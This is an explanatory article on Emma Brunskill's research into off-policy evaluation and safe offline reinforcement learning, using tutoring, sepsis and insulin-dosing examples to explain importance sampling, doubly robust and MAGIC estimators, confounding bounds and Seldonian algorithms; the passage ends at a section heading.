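# Emma Brunskill's research on safe offline reinforcement learning and off-policy evaluation

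## What problem does Emma Brunskill work on?

Emma Brunskill is a computer scientist at Stanford University who works on reinforcement learning, the part of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from experience which choices lead to good results. Most of her applications come from education and health care. Schools and hospitals often have records of past decisions and their outcomes, but don't know whether a proposed new way of deciding would be better. Much of Brunskill's work with her co-authors develops methods for estimating this from the records. They also develop methods for finding a better way of deciding when nobody has proposed one, while limiting the risk of making things worse.

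Suppose a program teaches fractions, and each time a student makes a mistake, it either shows a hint or lets the student try again unaided. A hint helps a stuck student continue, but a student who gets one after every mistake may never learn to find mistakes alone. After a year, the school has logs of several thousand sessions, and a teacher suspects that the program shows hints too early. The school could try several new rules on this year's students and keep whichever worked best, but some of those rules would be bad, and the students who got them would lose a year of learning fractions. Studying the existing logs would not put any student at risk.

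The rule for when to give hints is called a *policy*. For each situation, a policy gives the probability of taking each available action. Here, the situation might be the problem on the screen and the number of mistakes the student has made on it, and the actions are giving a hint or not giving one. The current program might give a hint with probability 0.3 after a first mistake and 0.8 after any later one. Because the program chooses at random, students in similar situations sometimes got a hint and sometimes did not, so the logs contain some evidence about both actions.

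The record of one student's session is called a *trajectory*. It lists the situation at the first mistake, what the program did and the result, then the same for each later mistake. The number of decisions in it is the *horizon*. To compare sessions, the school has to assign a number, called a *reward*, to each result. It might give one point whenever the student solves the next problem unaided. The total reward over the session is the *return*. A student who makes four mistakes, and solves the next problem unaided after the first, third and fourth of them, has a return of 3.

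One good session proves little, so what matters about a policy is its average return. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a review of the theory, write it as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward after decision $t$ (counting from zero), and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all possible sessions in which $\pi$ makes the decisions. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the student above would score 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 2.54 instead of 3. There is little reason to discount in a short tutoring session, so one can leave $\gamma$ out.

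The *behaviour policy* is the policy that made the decisions in the logs, in this case the present program. The *evaluation policy* is the one the school is thinking of adopting, such as the teacher's proposal to stay silent after a first mistake and hint after every later one. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the average return of the evaluation policy from sessions that the behaviour policy produced. *Offline reinforcement learning*, also called batch reinforcement learning, starts without the teacher's proposal. An algorithm has to produce a policy from the same logs, without any new trials.

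Evaluation produces a number and offline learning produces a policy, but offline learning relies heavily on evaluation. In the simplest scheme that Jiang and Xie describe, the algorithm estimates the return of every policy in some class, keeps the one with the highest estimate, and then estimates that policy's return again on sessions held back from the search. The new estimate is needed because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually inflated by chance.

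Jiang and Xie explain why evaluation is hard by comparing it with ordinary classification. To estimate how often a program misjudges whether a photograph contains a cat, someone can run it on 1,000 labelled photographs it has not seen before and count the errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, the observed error rate will be within about 4.3 percentage points of the true rate with 95% probability. The same photographs can be used to test any other program, because their labels do not depend on what a program guesses.

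Hints are different because when the program gave one, the school knows what happened next but can never know what would have happened without it. The school also can't simply compare students who got hints with those who didn't. The present program hints more after repeated mistakes, so the hinted students were already struggling more, and hints could look harmful even if they help. An early hint also changes which situations the student gets into later, so the teacher's policy would have produced different sessions from the ones on file. The school has to work out how those sessions would have gone.

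### Why most reinforcement learning does not carry over

The best-known successes of reinforcement learning, such as the programs that mastered Go and StarCraft, did not have this difficulty because their developers had a simulator. A game-playing program can find out what follows a different move by playing it. Jiang and Xie point out that much of reinforcement learning is therefore closer to computation than to learning in the everyday sense. The computer already contains the rules of the environment, and the researcher's problem is to find a good policy with a given amount of computing, some of which is used to generate practice games.

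Most of these algorithms are also *online*, meaning that they collect their own data by trying things out. They make their worst decisions at the start, when they know least. A program can lose its first hundred thousand games of Go without harming anyone, but a tutoring program that learned this way would teach real children badly at first.

Jiang and Xie think accurate simulators of human psychology and biology are difficult to come by, so the school may struggle to build a simulated student for the algorithm to practise on. Tutoring software for mathematics often relies on a statistical model of how students learn, with its parameters fitted to the student population as a whole. In *Emma Brunskill*, a research statement from about 2020, Brunskill reports that her group showed this can leave some students with too little support, even where adaptive tutoring is beneficial overall. An algorithm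 that practised on a simulated average student would probably go wrong in a similar way, and the simulation would not reveal it.

Brunskill wrote in her research statement that most of the field's recent work had gone into settings with good or perfect simulators, where millions of trials are easy to run. She chose applications that "lack good simulators and are inherently data limited", such as treating patients with advanced liver cancer and training people to be computer technicians. The statement is some years old, but in 2025 Jiang and Xie still describe much of experimental reinforcement learning as relying on simulators, and they list adaptive clinical trials and online education among the uses for which that approach falls short.

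Jiang and Xie grant that online learning can also work outside a simulator where each trial takes few resources and little is at stake. Brunskill does use simulators as test beds. Her work on insulin dosing used a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, because experimenting on real patients would have been dangerous. The algorithm still had only a few months of data per simulated patient, about what a real clinic might have.

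Part of Brunskill's research does allow new trials and aims to keep them few. She says that for 20 years nobody knew how fast any program could possibly learn to make good decisions by trial and error, even in problems small enough to list every situation in a table. Her group's results, together with matching lower bounds, settled the main term in that limit for such problems under the two usual measures: regret, which is the reward a program misses while learning, and "probably approximately correct", which concerns how long a program takes to become nearly optimal with high probability. These results cover the worst case, and learning usually goes far better in practice, so the group also built an algorithm whose guarantee improves on easier problems without requiring advance information about how easy they are.

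For the school, this would mean a small, well-designed trial instead of a large, untargeted one. But as Brunskill says, many schools and hospitals do not yet allow such experiments, and some may never allow them. They do hold large stores of records, so she is interested in learning from those.

A policy can only choose among the actions people give it, and better learning, whether from trials or from logs, cannot remove that limit. If a tutoring system can only give a hint or stay silent, and neither does much for a student who never understood what a denominator is, even the best policy will teach that student poorly. Brunskill has also worked on this problem, with algorithms that decide when and where to ask a human expert to add a new action, such as a worked example.

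### What "safe" means

In this research "safe" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. It refers to a statistical limit on a harm that someone has specified in advance. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, give the definition that the later chapters of Brunskill's work build on; she is one of the four authors, and the paper is an early version of one that *Science* published in 2019. The requirement is

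$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

$D$ is the data, here the school's logs. $a$ is the learning algorithm, and $a(D)$ is the policy it returns given those logs. The function $g$ measures the harm, and $\delta$ is the largest probability of harm the user will accept.

Suppose the school worries most that a new hint policy will make students give up. The school marks each session in the logs as abandoned or finished, and defines $g$ as the share of sessions students would abandon under the new policy minus the share under the present one. If students now abandon 10% of sessions, $g$ is zero or less for any policy that keeps the share at 10% or below. If the school sets $\delta$ at 0.05, a safe algorithm has at most a 5% chance of returning a policy that raises the abandonment rate.

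The 5% is the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a policy that makes abandonment more common. This can happen if the logs, by chance, contain an unusual run of students that makes a bad policy look good. If a hundred schools with similar students each ran the algorithm on their own logs, we would expect at most five to end up with such a policy. This doesn't mean that 95% of students are protected. Even at the other schools, a student might give up who would have continued under the old policy, because $g$ concerns the average over students. A school that worries about a particular group can add a constraint for that group, with its own $g$ and $\delta$, since the definition allows any number of constraints.

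The school only has to recognise an abandoned session. Nobody knows how often each possible policy would make students give up, so the algorithm estimates this, and its designer must make sure that the estimates justify the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues wanted designers to have this responsibility because the people who use such algorithms tend to be experts in teaching or medicine and may know little statistics. The same definition also works if the school counts a lower average return as the harm. "Safe" then means that the new policy is, with the chosen probability, no worse than the present one.

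Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address how to give machines a sense of morality, and that it does not deal with harms the user never thought of. In the school's case, a policy could keep students from giving up by handing them the answer after every mistake. The abandonment rate would fall and the policy would count as safe, but the students would learn less arithmetic. To prevent this, the school would have to anticipate the problem and add another constraint.

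This is a modest notion of safety, but it is worth taking seriously because its modesty makes the claim checkable. The logs contain evidence about how often students abandon sessions, but not about whether a policy is good for children in general. Much therefore depends on the people who choose the harm and the value of $\delta$, and the mathematics can't determine whether they chose well.

### Career

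Brunskill has degrees from the University of Washington, Oxford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where she received a doctorate in computer science in 2009, according to King Center on Global Development's *Emma Brunskill*. She was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley and an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University before moving to Stanford in 2017. She is now a tenured associate professor of computer science there and, as Stanford Graduate School of Education's *Emma Brunskill* confirms, an associate professor of education by courtesy. Stanford's pages list different positions for her at Stanford HAI, the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Stanford University's *Emma Brunskill*, a profile with course listings for 2025–26, lists her as a faculty affiliate, while Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* lists her as a faculty associate director.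 The second page is newer, since it also lists the statistician Emmanuel Candès as an associate director, an appointment that Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026) announced as still to come in May 2026. She is also affiliated faculty at the separate Stanford Center for AI Safety, whose *Executive Overview* (2026) describes her connection to the subject as reinforcement learning with safety constraints and sample efficiency, for use in the real world.

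## How can a new policy be judged from records of old decisions?

Because the current hint program chooses at random, some sessions in the school's logs went exactly as they would have under the teacher's policy. The school can give those sessions extra weight.

The teacher wants silence after a student's first mistake and a hint after every later one. The current program stays silent after a first mistake with probability 0.7 and gives a hint after each later one with probability 0.8. When a student makes four mistakes on a problem, the program therefore does exactly what the teacher wants with probability 0.7 × 0.8³, or about 0.36. The school can give each session where this happens a weight of 1/0.36, or about 2.8, give the others a weight of zero, and average the weighted returns.

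This method is *importance sampling*. With $n$ sessions, the estimate is

$$\hat{J}(\pi_e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi_e(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}.$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy, $\pi_e$ is the evaluation policy, $G_i$ is the return of session $i$, and $T$ is the number of decisions in it. The situation and action at decision $t$ are $s_{i,t}$ and $a_{i,t}$. The students' reactions affect the probability of a session equally under both policies, so they cancel in the weight, and the school needs no theory of how children learn fractions. The estimate is also unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many sets of logs.

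### The cost of long sessions

A single set of logs can still give an estimate that is far off. Suppose the old program gives a hint after each mistake with probability 0.5, and the new one would do so with probability 0.9. Each hint multiplies a session's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each mistake without a hint multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A session with ten hints in a row gets a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357.

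About 35% of ten-mistake sessions would consist entirely of hints under the new policy, compared with one in 1,024 under the old one. A school with 1,000 records should expect about one such session, which would have to represent more than a third of the sessions under the new policy. There is a 38% chance that the logs contain none. If they happen to contain three, the estimate depends mostly on how those three students did.

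The average squared weight measures how bad this is. For one decision it is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64, and for ten it is 1.64¹⁰, or about 141. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 records then carry about as much information as 1,000/141, or 7, sessions run under the new policy. With twenty decisions per session, the school would need about 141,000 records to get the same information.

One partial remedy is *weighted importance sampling*, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. A session with a weight of 357 then counts as a share of the total weight, so the estimate can never exceed the highest return on record. This method introduces some bias, which shrinks as records accumulate. With only one session, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate is that student's return under the old policy.

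### Correcting a model of the students

The school could instead fit a statistical model of its students to the logs and run the new policy on simulated students. In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill (2016) compare this approach with importance sampling. The model's estimates vary little from one set of logs to the next because they involve no large weights. But if the model leaves out something important, such as how tired a student is, its estimate may be wrong however many logs the school collects. Thomas and Brunskill judge estimators by mean squared error, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias, so a little bias is worth accepting if it removes a lot of variance.

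It is possible to use the records to correct the model. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended a method of this kind from single decisions to sequences. In the form that Thomas and Brunskill give it, the *doubly robust* estimator is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \hat{v}(s_{i,0}) + \sum_{i}\sum_{t} \gamma^t w_{i,t}\Big[r_{i,t} + \gamma \hat{v}(s_{i,t+1}) - \hat{q}(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t})\Big].$$

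The model predicts a return of $\hat{v}(s)$ from situation $s$ onwards, or $\hat{q}(s,a)$ if action $a$ comes first. The weight $w_{i,t}$ is the importance weight of session $i$ up to and including decision $t$, divided by $n$.

The calculation starts from what the model predicts for each student and then adds a correction for every decision on record. Suppose the model predicts 2 more points after a hint. The student earns 1 point and reaches a situation from which the model predicts another 1.3. The student has done 0.3 better than predicted, and the calculation multiplies only this 0.3 by the importance weight, whereas plain importance sampling would multiply the whole return. With a good model, the large weights mostly multiply small numbers. The corrections also remove a bad model's error on average, provided the school has the old policy's probabilities right.

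The corrections can still make the estimate worse. Even a perfect model cannot predict whether a particular student will make a mistake on the next problem, so individual corrections are rarely zero. They average out to zero in the long run, but in a small set of logs, a few corrections with very large weights can pull the estimate far from the correct value the model gave.

Thomas and Brunskill's *weighted doubly robust* estimator, WDR, keeps the formula but divides each weight by the sum of all sessions' weights at that decision instead of by $n$. In their simulations, it had the lowest error of all the estimators that used importance weights, and every other one had more than ten times WDR's error at some point. They also compared WDR with the model alone. On a problem they designed to make the model settle on the wrong answer, the model's error stopped falling while WDR's kept shrinking,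 but the model had lower error than WDR on another problem, where it quickly became correct.

Their other estimator, MAGIC, avoids the choice between WDR and the model by combining them. An estimate can use WDR for the first few decisions of a session and the model for the rest. The switch can come anywhere from the start of the session, which gives the pure model estimate, to the end, which gives WDR. MAGIC computes estimates for several switching points and takes a weighted average, with the weights chosen to minimise the estimated variance plus squared bias.

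The variance is fairly easy to estimate from the logs, but the bias is harder because it depends on the number the school wants to know. Thomas and Brunskill place a confidence interval around the WDR estimate and take each estimate's distance from that interval as its bias. (Their formula uses a 50% interval, although the sentence before it gives 10%.) With few records, the interval is wide, so most of the estimates lie inside it and MAGIC treats them as unbiased. As records accumulate, the interval narrows and a wrong model gets less weight.

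In the tests, MAGIC generally matched or beat the better of WDR and the model, though it did slightly worse than the model when the model was correct. Its best result was on a problem where important information was missing early in each session, as when a tutoring program does not yet know what a new student understands. MAGIC beat every other estimator there by relying on the records early and on the model later. A version that could only mix the full WDR and model estimates did relatively poorly.

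These problems were small, and Thomas and Brunskill designed some of them to bring out particular strengths and weaknesses. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) reports a much broader comparison, the Caltech benchmark, which covers 33 methods and eight environments, with horizons from 2 to 1,000 decisions. It included seven versions of MAGIC, each with a different way of predicting returns. No method or class of methods was consistently best, so MAGIC's early results do not make it a safe default. A school also can't easily find out which method suits its own logs, because it has no sessions from the new policy to check against.

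### Choosing between two policies

Evaluation is often used to choose between policies. Brunskill's group, for example, used importance sampling to select a policy for the educational game Refraction. In *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) call a selection method fair if it picks the better of two policies at least half the time. They show that importance sampling can be unfair even though its estimates are unbiased.

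Their example is a chain of ten positions. Moving left earns 1 point and returns the player to the start. Moving right earns nothing until the tenth position, where every further move right earns 10. The recorded policy chooses each of the 200 moves in a trajectory by coin toss. One candidate policy moves left 99% of the time, and the other moves right 99% of the time. Both differ equally from the recorded policy, but the one that moves right is clearly better. Yet with 1,000 trajectories, importance sampling gives the worse policy the higher estimate about 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling does so about 95% of the time.

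Importance sampling is still unbiased here because its estimate for the better policy is usually much too low and very occasionally much too high, so the average is right. But a school chooses only once, from one set of logs. Doroudi and colleagues point out that a person glancing at the data would see the pattern at once. Importance sampling cannot use even a simple pattern because it assumes almost nothing about the environment.

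Their other example is more worrying for education. Sessions last either 2 or 80 decisions, with equal probability whatever the policy does. One policy earns points in the short sessions and has a true return of about 1.4, while the other earns them in the long sessions and has a true return of about 39.5. The typical importance sampling estimates were 0.98 for the first policy and 0.01 for the second, because the weight of a long session is a product of 80 ratios, which is nearly always close to zero in the logs. Students can leave a tutoring program at any time, so a policy that drives them away produces short sessions and may get a higher estimate as a result.

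Doroudi and colleagues reduce this distortion by estimating returns separately for each session length and then recombining them. This worked well in their tests, but it is a heuristic. They also prove that importance sampling is fair if there are enough data. The number of sessions required depends on the largest possible weights and returns and on the true gap between the policies. For two hint policies with weights of up to 357, returns of up to 10 points and true averages one point apart, the condition requires nearly 18 million sessions. The bound is loose and the real requirement may be far smaller, but a school that insisted on this guarantee could rarely compare policies.

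### Remedies for long horizons

The trouble comes from multiplying many ratios, so one remedy is to multiply fewer. *Per-decision* importance sampling weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that moment, since later ones cannot affect it. For example, a hint given after a student's eighth mistake cannot affect a point earned after the second. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) introduced a more radical method that replaces the product with a single ratio, which measures how much more often the new policy would bring students to a given situation and action than the old one did. This method requires the recorded situation to contain everything that affects what happens next.

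Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that neither per-decision weighting nor the single ratio always reduces variance. In one of their examples, with only two decisions, plain importance sampling has a variance of 0.23, compared with 0.27 for per-decision weighting and 0.32 for the single ratio, even when the ratio is known exactly. The three methods rank differently in their other two examples.

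Suppose, for example, that every student loses a point after the first decision and regains it after the second. The return is always 0, so plain importance sampling always gives 0. Per-decision weighting gives the loss and the gain different weights, so they don't cancel, and the estimate fluctuates around 0.

For long horizons, the usual intuition holds under certain conditions. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of plain importance sampling eventually grows exponentially with the number of decisions. With the single ratio, the variance grows only with the square of that number if the ratios have an upper limit. With per-decision weighting, it can still grow exponentially unless later rewards shrink fast enough. The result for the single ratio assumes that the ratio is known exactly, but a school would have to estimate it, which would add error.

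### What the records have to contain

All these estimators need *overlap*, which means the behaviour policy must sometimes have taken each action that the evaluation policy would take in the same situation. If the old program always hinted after a fifth mistake, the logs contain no examples of it staying silent at that point. Importance sampling would require dividing by zero, and a model would have to guess from other situations.

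They also need the records to contain everything that influenced both the decisions and their results. Otherwise there is *unobserved confounding*. A tutoring program can log all the information it uses, but doctors also act on how a patient looks and on conversations that nobody writes down. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020), Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, including Brunskill, ask how wrong an estimate could be as a result.

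They measure the strength of the confounding with a number $\Gamma$. Among patients with the same recorded history, the unrecorded factor can multiply the odds of one treatment over another by at most $\Gamma$. If $\Gamma$ is 1, there is no confounding. If it is 2, some patients might get antibiotics with probability 0.59 and others with the same recorded history with probability 0.41.

Even such a mild tendency can badly distort the evaluation if it affects every decision. Suppose a human tutor decides when to give hints, hints have no effect, and half the students are motivated and do well regardless. If the tutor gives hints to motivated students with probability 0.59 and to the others with probability 0.41, then among students who receive ten hints in a row, the motivated outnumber the rest by about 38 to 1. Hints will appear very effective, and more data will not correct the mistake.

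Namkoong and colleagues therefore focus on cases where only one decision, at a known point, is likely to be confounded. Their main example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An undiagnosed heart condition may affect whether a patient gets antibiotics on arrival, but they assume that staff then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

The records include outcomes for patients who got antibiotics, but not what would have happened if similar patients who went without had got them, so the method assumes the worst that $\Gamma$ permits. The unrecorded outcomes may follow a different distribution from the recorded ones, but the relative likelihood of any two outcomes can change by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. A regression that weights outcomes below the fitted value $\Gamma$ times as heavily as those above it gives a lower limit on the average unrecorded outcome.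 Combining this limit with the recorded outcomes gives a lower limit on the return of the whole policy, and assuming the best instead of the worst gives an upper limit.

They generated data with a true $\Gamma$ of 5 in a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions per patient. For any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6, their method showed that giving antibiotics at the start was better than withholding them. A cruder bound, which multiplies or divides the importance weights by $\Gamma$, stopped being informative at a $\Gamma$ of 1.75.

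Their other simulator compares two plans for children with autism who speak very little. In one, every child uses a speech-generating device throughout. In the other, a therapist first works on the child's language, and slow responders also get the device after 12 weeks. In a version where the therapist-first plan was worse, ordinary evaluation rated it higher, but the new bounds correctly showed that confounding with a $\Gamma$ of 2 could explain its apparent advantage. In a version where it was better, the bounds confirmed this for any $\Gamma$ up to 4.2.

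The data don't determine $\Gamma$, so someone who knows how the doctors decide has to judge what value is plausible. The method also has the weaknesses of importance sampling, and Namkoong and colleagues found that overlap became a problem beyond about ten decisions.

### Combining estimators and adding synthetic data

Brunskill's group has since returned to the problem that no estimator is best everywhere. *OPERA* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that takes a weighted average of any set of estimators. Unlike MAGIC, which mixes only WDR with a model and allows no negative weights, OPERA can weight an estimator negatively, so two estimators that err in the same direction can cancel each other's bias.

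To set the weights, OPERA estimates how large each estimator's error is and how the errors are correlated. It does this with a *bootstrap*, which draws many random samples from the logs, recomputes every estimate on each sample, and measures how far the results fall from the estimates on the full logs. The bootstrap misses any bias that is the same in every sample. In a test with 200 simulated sepsis patients, it understated the true error in all four comparisons, by factors of about 2 to 60. OPERA can still work well because its weights depend only on the relative sizes of the errors.

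The table gives the mean squared errors that Nie and colleagues report for the sepsis simulator. "Fitted Q" is a method that predicts returns directly from the logs without importance weights.

| Records | OPERA | Importance sampling | Weighted importance sampling | Fitted Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, full information | 0.221 | 0.275 | 0.300 | 0.245 |
| 1,000, full information | 0.171 | 0.172 | 0.295 | 0.300 |
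| 200, some information hidden | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.285 | 0.393 |
| 1,000, some information hidden | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.309 | 0.408 |

OPERA beats the best single estimator by 10% in the first row and by 2% or less in the others. These gains are modest, but the best single estimator changes between the first row and the second, and a hospital would not know which one to pick. When Nie and colleagues replaced the bootstrap with MAGIC's way of estimating bias, the combination did worse than the best single estimator in all four rows. On six datasets from simulated robots, OPERA had a lower error than all the alternatives they compared. It does less well with very little data because it has no step for throwing out bad estimators.

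A hospital cannot judge from a single estimate how far to trust it. In *PERRY* (2025), Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, including Brunskill, construct 95% confidence intervals, ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Their methods apply when an analyst supplements scarce records with synthetic patients from a fitted model. Simply pooling the records and the synthetic patients is dangerous. In the sepsis simulator, it produced an interval only 0.008 wide, which missed the true value.

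DR-PPI, their method for estimating a policy's overall average return, applies the doubly robust idea to whole trajectories. It fits the model on half of the records and averages the returns of synthetic patients under the new policy. Then, for each real patient in the other half, it takes the importance-weighted return and subtracts the average return of synthetic patients who started in the same condition. Adding the mean of these differences to the synthetic average corrects it. The halves then swap roles, and the final estimate is the average of the two results.

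In repeated trials on four problems, these intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time. On three of the problems, including one based on hospital records of patients receiving potassium, their width was within 1% of the width from plain importance sampling. On the fourth, a sepsis simulator, the width fell from 1.58 to 1.19, still more than half the range between certain death (−1) and certain discharge (+1).

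Another method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for the new policy's value for patients who start in a particular condition. It measures the differences between real and synthetic returns, reweights them to suit the new policy, and adds their central 95% to the synthetic estimate. On the potassium records, its interval was 0.13 wide, compared with 1.00 for an earlier method. Its intervals contained the true value 92% to 98% of the time, missing the 95% target on three of the four problems. With at most 50 trials per problem, chance could explain these shortfalls, but the proof also allows for some loss of coverage because the method approximates its weights.

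Both methods depend on knowing how likely the old policy was to choose each action. In a simulated inventory problem, the old policy chose each of 11 actions with probability 0.091. When Mandyam and colleagues shifted ten of those probabilities by 0.02, the share of intervals containing the true value fell from 96% to 82% for DR-PPI and from 98% to 84% for CP-Gen. Unlike a tutoring program, which can log its own probabilities exactly, a hospital has to estimate those of its doctors.

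## How can an algorithm learn from past records without making matters worse?

A school that can estimate the return of one hint policy can also use its logs to search for a better one, but the search tends to find policies that look good only by luck. One remedy is to keep the present policy unless the evidence for a new one is strong. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh took this approach in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), which concerned the choice of advertisements on web pages. The user sets a minimum return and a probability, and the algorithm proposes a new policy only if it can infer from the logs, with that probability, that the policy's return reaches the minimum. When the minimum is the present policy's return, the method is called *high-confidence policy improvement*.

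Brunskill was not an author of that paper, but she worked on its generalisation, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, which Thomas, da Silva and colleagues published in *Science* in 2019. The 2015 method could guard only against a lower return. That is not enough for insulin dosing, for example, where a policy can raise the return by reducing high blood sugar while making dangerously low blood sugar more common.

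### The Seldonian framework

The 2019 paper names its framework after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The designer of a *Seldonian algorithm* tries to solve

$$\arg\max_{a} f(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The constraints apply the earlier definition of safety to several harms, where $a$ is the algorithm and $D$ is the logs. The function $f$ measures how useful the algorithm is, for instance by the average return of its policies. An algorithm is Seldonian if it meets the constraints, even if it does not maximise $f$.

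Testing many policies separately and accepting any that passed at the 95% level would not be enough to meet the constraints. If 27 harmful policies each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the tests were independent, at least one would pass about 75% of the time.

The usual Seldonian algorithm avoids this by splitting the data. In the paper's grade-prediction experiment, 20% of the records go to *candidate selection*, which picks a single solution that seems likely to perform well and pass the later test. This step is designed to overestimate how strict the test will be, because otherwise too many candidates would fail.

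The other 80% of the records go to the *safety test*. The algorithm uses them to calculate an upper bound on $g$ that is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. If not, it returns "No Solution Found", and the school keeps its present policy. Candidate selection never uses these records, so a candidate that looked good by luck has no advantage in the test. The guarantee holds even if the selection step works badly.

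The test can use Hoeffding's inequality. If $m$ measurements of $g$ have mean $\bar{g}$ and lie in a range of width $b$, the upper bound is

$$\bar{g} + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Suppose students at a school abandon 30% of sessions, each held-back record gives a measurement between −1 and 1 (so $b$ is 2), and $\delta$ is 0.05. The mean is −0.10, which suggests that the candidate would cut abandonment to 20%. With 500 records, the margin is about 0.11 and the upper bound is about +0.01, so the candidate fails. With 1,000 records, the margin is about 0.08 and the upper bound is about −0.02, so it passes. This candidate would need 600 records to pass, but one that cut abandonment by only one percentage point would need about 60,000.

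Logs from another policy usually make this much harder, because importance weights widen the range. If the weights reach 357, as in the ten-hint sessions discussed earlier, $b$ is also about 357, and the candidate with a mean of −0.10 would need about 19 million records.

Thomas and colleagues therefore also use Student's t-test, which relies on how much the measurements vary instead of how much they could. It assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true. They call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if its guarantee rests on a reasonable but false assumption like this one. On invented data about job applicants, the version with Hoeffding's inequality needed around 300,000 records before it returned a solution more than half the time, while the t-test version needed around 10,000 and still failed less than 5% of the time. The assumption is more worrying for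 long sessions, because the average can depend on a few enormous weights and may be far from normally distributed.

According to the paper's contribution note, Thomas conceived the idea, with early guidance from Andrew Barto, and Thomas and Brunskill developed the formal framework. They also focused on the reinforcement learning experiments. Thomas and Bruno Castro da Silva focused on the grade predictions, and Stephen Giguere and Yuriy Brun focused on the classification experiments.

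### Grades and insulin

The framework applies to predictions as well as policies. In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues used nine entrance exam scores to predict the university grades of 43,303 students in Brazil. They defined the harm as a gap of more than 0.05 grade points, on a four-point scale, between the average prediction errors for men and women. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with gaps of 0.27 or 0.28. The quasi-Seldonian versions had gaps of 0.01 to 0.03, but their overall errors were slightly larger.

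A penalty for unequal errors could also work, but only if it was large enough. A small penalty left a gap of 0.26, while one ten times as large reduced it to 0.04. The user would have to find the right size, whereas the safety test limits the gap whatever penalty the user chooses.

This experiment is weak evidence of how often the algorithm fails, because the researchers trained it for each student on all the others, which made the 43,303 training sets almost identical. Their classification experiment was a better test because they drew 250 training sets of each size. The task was to predict whether a student's grade average would be at least 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Disparate impact and demographic parity compare how often men and women get a favourable prediction. Equal opportunity compares how often the classifier wrongly predicts low grades for each sex, and predictive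 equality compares how often it wrongly predicts high grades. Equalized odds covers both errors.

The user can type in such a definition as a formula. One example in UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, the researchers' plain-language account, requires the rates of wrongly unfavourable predictions for men and women to differ by at most 0.1. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers violated each of the five definitions less than 5% of the time at every data size. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one definition, and with small training sets they often violated even those they were designed for. The guarantee lowered accuracy in some cases and, with little data, often meant that no solution was returned. The tolerances were fairly generous. Under demographic parity, for example, the shares of men and women with favourable predictions could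 differ by 15 percentage points.

The third experiment adjusted insulin doses for a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. The dose before a meal was

$$\frac{\text{blood sugar} - 108}{CF} + \frac{\text{grams of carbohydrate}}{CR},$$

where $CF$ and $CR$ are settings that have to suit the patient. Before a 60-gram meal, with blood sugar at 158, settings of $CR = 10$ and $CF = 12.5$ give 10 units of insulin. Settings of 8.5 and 10 give about 12 units. For this patient the first pair is close to ideal, and the second often causes dangerously low blood sugar.

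The researchers assumed that a doctor had chosen a range for each setting and that the program picked a random pair of values from these ranges each day. The algorithm then looked for a better region among 27 preset ones, each a quarter of the size of the original. Because there were so few options, it tested all 27 on the same records instead of splitting the data, and it divided the 5% risk among the tests. The harm was an increase in low blood sugar, weighted by severity.

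In 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes found a new policy with one month of data and always found one with five months. None of these policies increased low blood sugar. A similar algorithm without the safety constraint often returned harmful policies when it had little data, although its objective also penalised low blood sugar. With about 75 days of data, it was safe about 95% of the time. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return solutions frequently at about the same point, so the safety guarantee caused little delay.

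The perfect record was partly due to a technique that used a model of a similar patient to make the estimates less variable. Without it, the algorithm increased low blood sugar in some trials, but well under the 5% limit. The rate also stayed well below that limit in tests on all ten simulated adults, with 32 trials each. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle and warn against using the algorithm on patients in its current form.

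### Distrusting what the records barely cover

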